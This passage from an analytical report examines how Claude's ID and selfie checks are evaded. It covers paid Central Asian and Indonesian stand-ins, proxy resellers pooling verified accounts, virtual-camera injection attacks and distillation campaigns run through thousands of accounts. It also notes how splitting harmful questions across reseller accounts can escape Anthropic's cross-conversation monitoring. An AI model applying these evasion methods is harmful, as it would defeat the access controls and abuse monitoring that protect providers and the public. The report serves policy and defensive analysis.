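| Knoot | $15,100 | Over $250,000 | 6% | 18 months |
| Prince | $89,000 | Over $943,069 | 9% | 18 months |
| The Wangs and four others | Nearly $700,000 | Over $5 million | 14% | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |

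The lenders' pay varied widely. Travis received at least $51,397, Salazar $4,500 and Phagnasay $3,450. The court ordered the three to forfeit sums that total almost exactly the $1.28 million in wages, which suggests that each must give up what employers paid in his name. If so, Travis received about 27% of those wages, Salazar 1.1% and Phagnasay 0.5%. It seems the lenders struck separate deals, with no going rate, and that some had little idea what their identities were worth.

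Even so, these buyers spent far more than those in the other markets. The Wangs' scheme used at least 80 stolen identities, so its American helpers received up to $8,750 per identity, while sellers asked $30 or less for an iris-verified World ID. The higher price covered months or years of service, including hosting and handling wages, but it shows how much a buyer will pay when access is valuable enough.

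Most of the difference probably comes from the value of a programming job. As a share of income, the helpers' cut is close to the 7% that a high-earning British courier would pay. But a government may also want more than the wages. One of the Wangs' overseas partners took export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. North Korea could reasonably pay for access like that even if the job lost money. A price that deters someone looking for a cheap chatbot subscription therefore may not deter a state.

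The prosecuted schemes may not be typical. Those in the table earned about $24.5 million over several years, a small fraction of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone. Helpers the police never found may have charged higher or lower fees.

### How investigators found them

Knoot hosted laptops for about 13 months, the three men who lent their own names took part for just over three years, and Prince's scheme ran for more than four. Employers were in contact with these workers throughout, yet none of the announcements about Chapman, Didenko, Knoot, Prince or the Wangs says that an employer's identity check exposed the scheme. But the announcements say little about how the investigations began, so a suspicious employer may have tipped off the police in some cases.

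In the Missouri case, the FBI interviewed the American with the four laptops in August 2019. Agents then followed the payments, and company records showed that 64 accounts had connections to a single internet address in Jilin, a Chinese province bordering North Korea. Many of the accounts listed the sanctioned North Korean firm that employed the workers. Agents also used search warrants to obtain Google and Microsoft records, which contained messages about using other people's identities to open accounts.

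The helpers also left plenty of evidence. Agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops and her notes. Didenko wrote in messages that he believed he was helping North Koreans. One of his customers asked him to send a laptop from one of his laptop farms to Chapman's, which connected the two cases.

With a large laptop farm, the workers need fewer helpers, but a single search can end dozens of jobs. The FBI says the workers now use more farms with fewer laptops at each. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal officers raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices, an average of fewer than five per home. Smaller farms make each raid less damaging, but the workers have to recruit more people, any of whom might expose them.

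Platforms can look for the same connections that investigators used. In the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), several governments list warning signs such as multiple accounts opened with one identity document, or many accounts used from one internet address. These signs are better evidence of who controls an account than a second check of the registered holder's passport. Honest remote workers can show some of them too, and the FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees. It recommends combining many weak signals and continuing to verify identity throughout employment.

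### Lending a name as a crime

Police can rarely arrest the worker abroad, but they can arrest the person at the delivery address. In April 2026, a judge sentenced the Wangs, who lived in New Jersey, to prison, one for nine years and the other for nearly eight. The other eight people charged in the case were still at large, and the State Department was offering up to $5 million for information.

Lenders can go to prison even if they use only their own names. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy for helping deceive companies about who they were hiring. Travis got a year in prison, and Vong got 15 months. Using stolen names can add a charge of aggravated identity theft, which carries a mandatory minimum of two years. Chapman and Didenko pleaded guilty to that charge.

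The financial penalties can be far larger than the fee. Phagnasay earned at least $3,450 and must forfeit $681,926, nearly 200 times as much. Knoot must forfeit the $15,100 he earned and pay the companies another $15,100. People who weighed these penalties against a fee of a few thousand dollars would presumably ask for much more.

Although prosecutors secured sentences against eight American laptop farmers in the five months to May 2026, there is no clear sign yet that helpers have become scarce or more expensive. Five months later, the FBI said that North Korean teams were using helpers for more tasks, partly to get around better detection and law enforcement. After the Texas raids, iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reported that researchers expected the disruption to be short-lived.

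The threat of prison deters only people who understand what they are doing. According to the FBI, North Korean workers seek out Americans with money problems and present the work as ordinary freelance jobs. They may claim to be Chinese nationals who need a temporary American presence, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Some helpers never learn who is paying them, and others find out only after they are involved. The FBI has seen workers threaten Americans with violence to keep them involved.

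Helpers can also use companies as cover. Prince's firm supplied supposedly "certified" workers to employers, and the Wangs set up businesses with no employees or operations to make their partners look legitimate. A provider that vets organisations as well as individuals, as OpenAI does for its strongest cybersecurity models, therefore has to establish who works at each organisation. Even an honest company could pass such a check and then give access to a North Korean it had unknowingly hired.

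The threat of prosecution also depends on where the lender lives. North Korean workers needed helpers in the United States because employers expected the workers to be there, and the FBI could arrest those helpers. An AI company that accepts identity documents from many countries lets buyers find lenders outside the United States. A villager in Sumatra who sells one account to a trader has much less reason to fear an American prosecutor than a soldier in Georgia does.

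## Claude's identity check and the people paid to pass it

Anthropic's identity check for Claude requires a photo ID and sometimes a selfie. That is much less than an American employer asks of a remote programmer, which can include an interview, a drug test and tax records. Russian and Chinese customers who can't pass the check in their own names can reportedly pay someone else to do it, with the cheapest offers at $50 or a little more.

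### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic asks for an original, physical document with a photograph, such as a passport, a driving licence or a national identity card. It accepts documents from most countries but refuses photocopies, screenshots, temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences. The user may also have to take a live selfie with a phone or webcam. Without a selfie, the check shows that somebody is holding the document, but not that it belongs to them.

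Persona collects and stores the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal. It promises not to train its models on them and to disclose them to outsiders only when legally required. Persona may also use them to improve its fraud detection.

Many users never see the check. Anthropic may ask for ID when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. It doesn't list the capabilities or explain what prompts a routine check. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, describes the policy as covering certain consumer uses, so the policy seems aimed more at individuals than at companies.

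Anthropic's instructions don't mention a limit on how many accounts one person may verify. They also don't mention repeating the check at fixed intervals, as the British delivery apps do. Anthropic may do both without announcing it. If it does neither, one paid person could pass the check for many customers and never have to see them again.

### The right passport in the wrong place

Anthropic offers Claude only in the countries and territories on a published list. An updated version took effect on 12 November 2026, and Antipov notes that mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau are not on it. Claude is not officially available in Russia either. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, for example through majority ownership, so a subsidiary in a supported country may not use Claude if its parent company is in Beijing.

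An identity document is a poor tool for enforcing either rule. A passport shows a person's citizenship, while the first rule concerns where people use Claude and the second concerns who controls a company. If Anthropic relies heavily on passports, it will tend to shut out a Russian programmer living in New Zealand, where Claude is allowed. It will also tend to admit anyone who pays a Tajik labourer on a Moscow building site to pass the check, because the labourer's passport is acceptable even though using Claude in Russia is not.

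### 5,000 roubles on a building site

Russian users began to face widespread checks in October 2026, according to Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026). By 25 November, the Telegram news channel Baza was reporting that intermediaries charged 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get an account verified. The intermediaries recruited citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on building sites and at other workplaces, and paid them a small fee to pass the checks. All three countries are on Anthropic's list of supported countries, according to Antipov's *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (2026).

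At a round rate of 80 roubles to the dollar, the service costs $50 to $63. These customers already have accounts, so this is the price of one verification, without a subscription. The worker's fee is described only as small. If it is a small share of the price, the intermediary keeps most of the money, as the middlemen who sold webmail accounts did.

The service appeared within two months of the first widespread checks. CAPTCHA-solving services adapted to a new puzzle about as quickly, but they already had workers solving puzzles. The Russian intermediaries had to find people with suitable passports, but Russia has a large Central Asian workforce and the job takes only a few minutes.

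Recruiting close to the customer also helps the intermediary if Anthropic asks for a second selfie. Somebody in Moscow may be able to find the same worker again, at least until the construction job ends.

### Accounts in Indonesian names

Chinese buyers can get a complete Claude account. Antipov reports that the Hong Kong news site HK01 found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians at 350 to 2,400 yuan ($50 to $343 at seven yuan to the dollar), depending on the subscription plan.

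Most of the price difference presumably pays for the larger subscription, because an Indonesian who passes the check does the same work whichever plan the buyer chooses. The price of the cheapest account, about $50, is therefore a rough upper limit on what the identity adds. The Russian price is similar but covers only the pass. Because the Chinese price also includes an account, the pass itself may well cost much less there.

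How sellers find Indonesians is less certain. The trader who claimed to have ridden from Bali to Sumatra did so in a RedNote post that the Indonesian news site Tirto.id described. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), an article on an Indonesian blog, examines similar claims that circulated on X in early November. One post described a "Claude KYC" business that visited villages in western Indonesia, verified residents in person and paid them in cash. The blog found no confirmation from Anthropic or the police.

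Another of those posts describes an older scheme involving a share-trading app that gave new users free shares worth 100,000 rupiah, or about $6. Recruiters reportedly went to poor villages, signed up the residents, sold the shares and gave the villagers rice. Nobody has confirmed this story either, and the blog warns against treating the two schemes as one operation. If it is true, recruiters found it worthwhile to visit villages for about $6 a person, so it would easily be worthwhile for accounts that sell for $50.

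Some buyers have looked for a way to avoid paying a real person. Antipov describes discussions in Chinese-language forums about services that generate fake documents with AI. Forum members complained about the picture quality and warned that the operators might be collecting customers' photographs. Anthropic requires a physical document, which makes such pictures less useful and should push buyers towards paying real people.

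The evidence for these claims varies a great deal.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Russian intermediaries charge 4,000–5,000 roubles | Baza, relayed by Life.ru; Antipov gives the same prices | Fair for an asking price, but probably a single original report |
| Central Asian workers take the check | The same reports | Plausible; no count of workers or successful passes |
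| Accounts in Indonesian names cost 350–2,400 yuan | Advertisements found by HK01, relayed by Antipov | Fair for an asking price; nothing on whether the accounts worked |
| A trader paid villagers in Sumatra | A RedNote post, described by Tirto.id | Weak; no confirmed sale |

None of these reports includes a test purchase like those researchers have made of Google accounts and social media engagement. Until someone makes test purchases of Claude accounts, the only known prices are sellers' asking prices, and the number of sales is unknown.

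### What the buyer gets for the money

Sellers of the Indonesian accounts did not guarantee them against closure. Life.ru warns that Russians can lose their accounts after paying for verification. Izvestia's *Код вне доступа* (2026) reported in November that fraudsters were selling Russians overpriced accounts that might not work. Buyers have little recourse, since complaining to Anthropic would mean admitting to the purchase.

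How long an account lasts affects its daily cost more than whether the pass costs 4,000 or 5,000 roubles. A $60 pass costs 16 cents a day if the account lasts a year, $2 a day if it lasts 30 days, and $60 if Anthropic closes it the next morning. If only half of the passes work and sellers give no refunds, each figure doubles.

Huxiu's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese history of Claude bans, reports that Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That total covers every kind of violation, and many of the accounts may have been registered in bulk and never sent much traffic. Most of the closures also came before identity checks became widespread in Russia, so the total can't be used to estimate how long an account lasts before it is closed.

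Citing Anthropic's filing to go public, Huxiu also reports that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers the company later found to have broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Huxiu attributes a considerable part to Chinese users but gives no breakdown, and the total includes violations unrelated to where a customer lives. The filing does show that many of the people Anthropic removes are paying customers, so stricter enforcement costs the company some revenue, whereas a website that blocks a CAPTCHA-solving program usually loses nothing.

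The uncertainty has led Chinese users to swap unproven advice about how to keep an account. Huxiu reports that users were sharing templates for appeal letters as early as August 2024, and that they trade theories about why some accounts last for years while others close within a minute. Meanwhile, Claude has gained a Chinese interface and a payment option for UnionPay, the Chinese card network. Some users took these changes as signs that Anthropic was about to welcome them, and others joked that they were a trap.

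### What 27 million rejected selfies leave out

Persona has the best data on attempts to cheat selfie checks, though it doesn't report Anthropic's users separately. In its study of rejected selfies, Persona excluded those that failed because of bad lighting or a covered face, and sorted the rest by how the attacker delivered the picture and whether it involved AI.

| | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
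|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

Presentation attacks are the most common because they are easy. Most of the injection attacks (82%) used basic virtual cameras, programs that present a recording to the computer as if it came from a webcam.

Even attackers who injected video used real people about three times as often as AI-generated faces. Persona suggests they were trying to avoid software that looks for signs of AI. According to Coco Tang, a product architect at the company, many of the videos come from people who "get paid but don't fully understand what's happening" or who were tricked into sharing a selfie. Persona gives no figure for either group. In early 2025, it passed on reports of marketplaces selling a person's details, documents and video selfie together for $12.

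The person in such a video has sold a recording that the buyer can try on one company after another. When a Tajik worker sits in front of the camera instead, the appearance works only once, but there is no recording for the software to detect. The Russian price is four or five times that of the $12 package. Customers may be paying part of the difference for a better chance of passing, but the two prices come from different years and different buyers, and the Russian one includes the intermediary's service.

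Persona's totals count attempts rather than people, so a bot that tries 100,000 times adds as much to them as 100,000 people who try once each. Persona's customers choose how strict their checks are, so a selfie that fails at one company might pass at another. Persona also treats every selfie in the data as fraudulent, although the software may have misjudged some honest users.

Persona counted only rejections, so estimating how many paid people passed requires knowing how often the software rejects them. Suppose 1,000 of the rejected selfies came from paid people (an invented number). If the software rejects half of all paid people, another 1,000 passed, but if it rejects only one in a hundred, 99,000 passed. Better disguises lower the number of rejections because more paid people pass.

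Anthropic could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of accounts that passed, asking each user for a new selfie at short notice and comparing it with the first. Some honest users would ignore the request, so the share who failed to respond would overstate the problem, but a different face would be hard to explain innocently. Anthropic has not published results from any test like this.

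Persona advises companies to ask users to make random movements, require a mobile device and record video during the selfie. A paid worker can meet these requirements as easily as a genuine customer. Persona also recommends checking whether a device looks risky and whether users have links to one another or to known fraud. These checks have a better chance of catching paid workers, because an intermediary who has dozens of them use the same phone creates a pattern that can't be seen in any one selfie.

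### Closed after passing

Anthropic can still close an account after verification. It lists four reasons for doing so, none of which is the person's citizenship: repeated violations of its usage policy, creation of the account from an unsupported location, other breaches of its terms, and use by someone under 18.

Russian passport holders living abroad complained in October 2026 that they had lost their Claude accounts after showing their passports. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), relaying a report by the Russian news site Meduza, describes a subscriber in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. The subscriber had a four-year visa, used Claude for work and said they did not live in Russia. Anthropic suspended the account immediately after the subscriber submitted a Russian passport, two days after taking a subscription payment. People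 with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories.

The complaints don't establish that Anthropic rejects Russian passports. The company may ask for ID mainly from users it already suspects, in which case many of them would lose their accounts whatever passport they showed. Someone who moved from Russia may also have lost their account because they created it there or logged in during a visit. One user in Georgia shared a message, apparently from Anthropic, which said that its systems had detected many "signals" of policy violations and that its staff had reviewed them. Tech Times UK could not establish that the message was authentic. People who passed with a Russian passport and kept their accounts had no reason to post about it.

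A fair test of whether nationality matters would compare Russians abroad with other foreigners in the same country whom Anthropic also asked for ID, but only Anthropic has the data. I think nationality probably plays some part, because the New Zealand suspension came so soon after the user submitted the passport. But I can't tell from a handful of self-reported cases whether it was decisive or one signal among many.

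Antipov mentions another reason accounts might close after a successful check. In September 2026 Persona introduced Escalated Verifications, which lets a company re-examine suspicious checks after they are complete. It is not known whether Anthropic uses the product or how often it catches stand-ins. A company using it could close an account sooner if a paid stand-in had verified it, but could also close an honest user's account without any visible cause.

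Anthropic's appeal figures give a minimum for mistaken closures of every kind. According to Huxiu, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 of those closures (3.5%), and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11% of those appealed. The 42,000 is a minimum because some honest users will have given up or lost their appeals. Applying the 11% rate to all closures would give 1.2 million mistakes, but that is almost certainly too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and operators of bulk accounts rarely do.

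Huxiu described a Chinese user who had expected to lose Claude someday for living in mainland China. After more than a year, Anthropic instead closed the user's account because its systems judged the user to be under 18. An adult in a supported country can easily correct that mistake with an ID check. A Chinese identity card would prove this user's age, but it would also give Anthropic another reason to keep the account closed.

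Wrongful account closures can also create customers for the intermediaries. A Russian in Tbilisi who has lost an account may pay 5,000 roubles to get back to work. That buyer is no more dangerous than before, but now uses Claude under a stranger's name, so Anthropic knows less about them than when it had their real passport.

### The person whose name is on the account

The person paid to pass the check faces risks that last much longer than the check itself. Bhyllabus l'énigme points out that if the recruiter sets up the email address, password and recovery number, the person who showed the ID never controls the account. They are paid once and can't close the account or see what somebody does with it. The recruiter may also keep the pictures of the ID and the selfie and try them on other services, including financial ones.

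If the buyer committed a crime, Anthropic might have to give police the villager's identity document and perhaps an image of the villager's face. The villager might be able to explain what happened, but would need to remember a stranger who visited months earlier and admit taking the money.

Someone paid to pass Claude's identity check has a harder time undoing the arrangement than someone who sold a World ID, which the seller can reclaim at an orb. Claude's appeal form is available only to someone logged in to the closed account, so the buyer can use it and the registered person usually can't. Anthropic has a separate form for questions about identity verification, which the registered person could use if they knew that it existed and that a Claude account had been opened in their name.

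That weakness suits buyers. A villager without the password can't take the account back, so the buyer mainly has to worry about Anthropic.

Bhyllabus l'énigme advises people who have already signed up to change the password, log out other devices and replace the recovery details with their own, which works only if they still have some access. It also argues against blaming the villagers, since cash in hand can seem more real than a digital risk to someone short of money. The same may be true of workers on a Russian building site, who also have to worry about their position in a foreign country.

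An AI company could reduce some of this harm at little cost. During the check, it could tell the person, in the language of their identity document, that they are opening an account in their own name and that others may trace its use to them. It could also let them close the account later with the same face and document, without a password. Some recruits would still accept the money, and Idena's experience suggests that few would act on a warning. But those who changed their minds could close the account themselves, and buyers would have to allow for that risk when setting a price.

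## Proxy resale: many users behind one Claude account

A verified Claude account can serve far more people than the one who bought it. A *proxy reseller* sends many customers' requests to a model through accounts the reseller controls. Only one person has to pass the identity check for each account, because the customers never register with Anthropic and nobody asks them for a document or a selfie.

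Chinese developers call such a service a transfer station (中转站). Qian, who investigated the trade in May 2026, explains that the reseller runs a server in a country where Anthropic offers Claude. The server receives a customer's request, forwards it to Anthropic as though the request had come from the server itself, and returns the answer. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and doesn't need a foreign bank card or a VPN.

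### Suppliers, resellers and customers

Resellers buy most of what they need from specialists. Account merchants register or acquire Claude accounts in bulk, other suppliers sell phone codes and foreign payment cards, and a few programmers study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. Resellers spread requests across the accounts and try to retire each one before Anthropic notices it. Their customers include individual programmers, companies, developers who build Claude into their own apps, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale.

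Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, according to Qian. So if Anthropic shuts out one reseller, the account merchants can supply another, and the customers can move there. Chinese law also encourages resellers to stay small. AI services need government approval, which transfer stations lack. Most escape punishment, but the risk grows with the size of the business.

Some of this is easy to confirm because developers keep public lists that rank resellers by price and reliability. But Qian's description of the customers is based on informal conversations. Her report that agents travel to Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will pass checks in person is based on informal conversations and desk research.

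The size of the trade is uncertain. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building as saying that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) cites a South Korean newspaper's report of tens of thousands of such businesses in China, but doesn't explain where that number comes from.

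### One yuan for a dollar's worth of Claude

Resellers usually charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, for usage that Anthropic would bill at $1. Qian found that discounts of 70% to 90% are normal. A reseller who paid Anthropic's full rate would lose money on every request, so resellers must have a cheaper source.

One source is the shared subscription, where a reseller divides one plan's allowance among several customers. Anthropic's Max plan costs a flat $200 a month, and a heavy user gets far more from it than $200 would buy at the pay-as-you-go rate. If the reseller charges one yuan per dollar of usage at the official price, it has to sell $1,400 of usage to recover the $200 (about 1,400 yuan). Qian doesn't estimate how much usage one plan yields.

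An identity check adds little to the cost of a shared plan. Suppose a reseller pays $50, roughly the cheapest advertised price, to get an account verified. That adds 25% to the reseller's costs if the account lasts one month and about 4% if it lasts six, and the reseller can divide the expense among all the customers.

Some resellers instead register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free usage that has come with new accounts. At one yuan per dollar of usage, each $5 credit sells for about 71 cents, so paying someone $50 to pass an ID check would lose money. If Anthropic checked everyone's ID before granting free credit, it would probably end this tactic, even though people can be paid to pass the check. Like a CAPTCHA, an ID check works best against people who earn little from each account.

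Resellers also buy other customers' unused allowances and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. Some use accounts paid for with stolen cards, which cost them almost nothing. Qian could not establish how much of the supply is stolen. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises a separate investigation by Matt Lenhard, who also found free-trial abuse and stolen cards. Lenhard found other resellers who disputed card payments afterwards, and some who sent requests through companies' poorly protected customer-service chatbots. Those companies pay for the requests, and they may have passed every identity check honestly.

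Resellers may also make money from their customers' conversations. Every prompt and answer passes through the reseller's server, including long records of AI agents fixing real software, which are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their profit from these logs. Qian treats this claim as unverified. She found collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but their origin is unclear, so they may not have come from resellers. If the developers are right, a reseller could use profit from the logs to cover the cost of identity checks without raising prices.

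### Whether customers get the model they ordered

A reseller can also cut costs by answering with a cheaper model than the one advertised. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested for this at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre. They searched the code published with research papers for unofficial services that sold access to AI models, and found 17, used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 have since closed.

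The researchers audited three services between September and December 2025, not all 17 as Qian writes. At each one they tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They did not test Claude. They mainly used *fingerprinting*, which means sending a model a set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. The method was right 96% of the time on models whose identity the researchers knew. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model, the closest match was not the advertised model.

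In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, so the customer wasn't cheated. The most serious case involved two services whose GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model, even though one of them charged OpenAI's full price. But those services scored only two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, and a model that small should have done much worse. Fingerprinting may therefore be better at detecting that something is wrong than at identifying the substitute.

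In the most striking result, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% of the questions in a medical exam right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Qian presents this as an example of model swapping, but Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but limited how much it could reason before answering. Higher prices did not predict better results, though 24 combinations are too few to rule out a modest link.

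The audit can't show how often Claude's resellers do the same. If they do it often, real access costs more than the advertised price. A customer who pays one yuan per dollar of usage but reaches Claude only half the time pays two yuan per dollar of actual Claude usage.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Some customers want Claude's answers as training data. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. AI companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but their terms of use forbid customers to copy a leading model this way without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. In a later letter to US senators, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen (Freifeld,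 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

| Accused company | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not published | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Over 3,400 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not published | Unknown |
| The three together | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
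| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026. Over those 45 days, accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. With enough accounts, a company can collect millions of answers while each account looks fairly ordinary.

Anthropic says the three developers named in February reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House both treat proxies as a tool that a few Chinese laboratories designed for distillation, when most proxy customers just want to use Claude. Her criticism fits the White House better, since Anthropic's report describes commercial services with other customers.

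Anthropic began asking selected users for ID and a selfie in April 2026, the month the Alibaba campaign started. It has not published how many of the almost 25,000 accounts faced the check, or whether anyone was paid to pass it. The campaign therefore shows that a selective check did not prevent a very large network from operating, but it does not show how well such a network would survive if every account required ID and a selfie.

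In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to distil American models (quoted in ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*). He promised to share information with AI companies and to explore ways to hold the organisations accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to identify both the laboratories and the suppliers of fraudulent accounts, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

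DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models* that Alibaba had no comment. The Chinese government answered in July, after American officials threatened sanctions. Its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

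The ministry's reply doesn't address the accounts or the traffic that Anthropic described. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check its figures because it hasn't released the underlying records. Anthropic does say that other companies in the industry had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. Just Security supports action against the laboratories but acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how much any of them depends on distillation.

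### What Anthropic can see, and whom it can't

Anthropic found these campaigns by comparing accounts with one another. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. According to Anthropic, in a typical distillation campaign, hundreds of accounts together send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

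Resellers did not hide these customers completely. With the help of technical data attached to the requests, Anthropic traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

A reseller's customer who asks only one harmful question is much harder to trace. Anthropic receives the question and can refuse to answer it, but the internet address and payment are the reseller's, and any ID Anthropic asked for belongs to whoever passed the check. The reseller may know who sent the question, but has no reason to tell Anthropic and may know only a WeChat name.

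In an invented example, a reseller has 1,000 customers and 100 accounts. One customer sends ten questions about attacking a power grid, and the reseller's software happens to spread them over ten accounts. Each account's history then contains one of those questions among hundreds of programming tasks from other customers. Even if Anthropic closes all ten accounts, the customer can continue through the other 90, and uninvolved customers also briefly lose access.

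Qian warns that an attacker could also divide a harmful task into steps that look innocent separately. Anthropic has used Clio, its system for detecting patterns across conversations, to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. But spammers send many similar requests, which makes them easier to spot than someone who sends ten different ones. Qian reports no case of an attacker using a reseller in this way.

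Anthropic can still act against the reseller without knowing who the customer is. If it can link all 100 accounts through shared payments or timing, it can close them together. That would interrupt the work of all the reseller's customers, including the attacker, but the attacker could look for another reseller.

### How quickly banned accounts return

Qian writes that suppliers can have a new proxy running within hours of a ban, but she gives no measurements. Anthropic agrees that a new account replaces each one it bans, but doesn't say how soon. It describes software that detects distillation and coordinated accounts, and it shares what it learns with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters most often used.

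Neither description shows whether the bans work, because fast replacement can still be expensive. A network that keeps 20,000 accounts running needs about 670 new ones a day if each lasts 30 days, and about 6,700 if each lasts three. A reseller with spare accounts can replace a banned one immediately. But if Anthropic closes accounts faster than merchants can supply them, the spares run out, and the reseller has to wait or pay more.

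An identity check could slow merchants' supply of accounts, but only if Anthropic applied it to most accounts and enforced a one-account-per-person rule like World ID's. Merchants can now register many accounts without showing anyone's face. IANS relays a report that they use email addresses they bought in bulk during earlier cryptocurrency ventures.

The bans cause some disruption. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Chinese users often say Anthropic suspended them without warning despite their precautions. Four of the 17 services in the CISPA study closed, which shows that such businesses can be short-lived, though the researchers don't know why, and possibly none of the four sold Claude.

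Stricter checks on individuals can also push resellers towards company accounts. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance, two large Chinese technology companies, had used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude. Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection and closing accounts worldwide, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. By October, IANS had relayed a report that resellers had set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States. These companies signed business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, which also sells access to Claude.

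A selfie from a shell company's director would show that the director exists, but Anthropic also needs to know who owns the company and who its customers are. A shell company costs more to set up than a personal account, but its account can carry far more traffic, so the cost per customer may be lower.

### Resale prices since the identity check

If the identity check had made accounts scarce, resale prices should have risen. The headline of a column published on 3 October 2026, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), put the price of American AI in China at 10% of the official rate. In May, about a month after the check began, Qian had written that buyers could usually get the same price, and sometimes paid 5%. IANS also wrote in October that the market had expanded rapidly. On 23 November, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reported that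 a network of resellers was still selling Chinese customers access to the leading American models.

The check had therefore not ended the trade by late November, and it had no obvious effect on prices by early October. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed, because no published data track the same resellers before and after the check. Early October may also have been too soon to see an effect, since widespread checks reached Russian users only that month. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that some users had lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude.

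Resellers' costs can also rise while their advertised prices stay the same. If accounts become more expensive, a reseller may keep charging one yuan per dollar but send more requests to a cheaper model or give each customer a smaller share of a subscription. To measure the identity check's effect, researchers would have to buy the same amount of usage from the same resellers every week, much as the Cambridge team tracks the prices of phone codes. They would also have to test whether the answers come from Claude.

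## OpenAI's vetted access to its strongest cybersecurity models

OpenAI lets ordinary customers use most of its models, but people have to apply before a model will help them with advanced hacking techniques. For its most permissive models, OpenAI checks an applicant's organisation and planned work as well as their ID. Someone paid to show their passport can't meet those conditions on that basis alone, so anyone trying to buy access would probably need help from someone who works at an approved organisation.

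### From an ID check to an application

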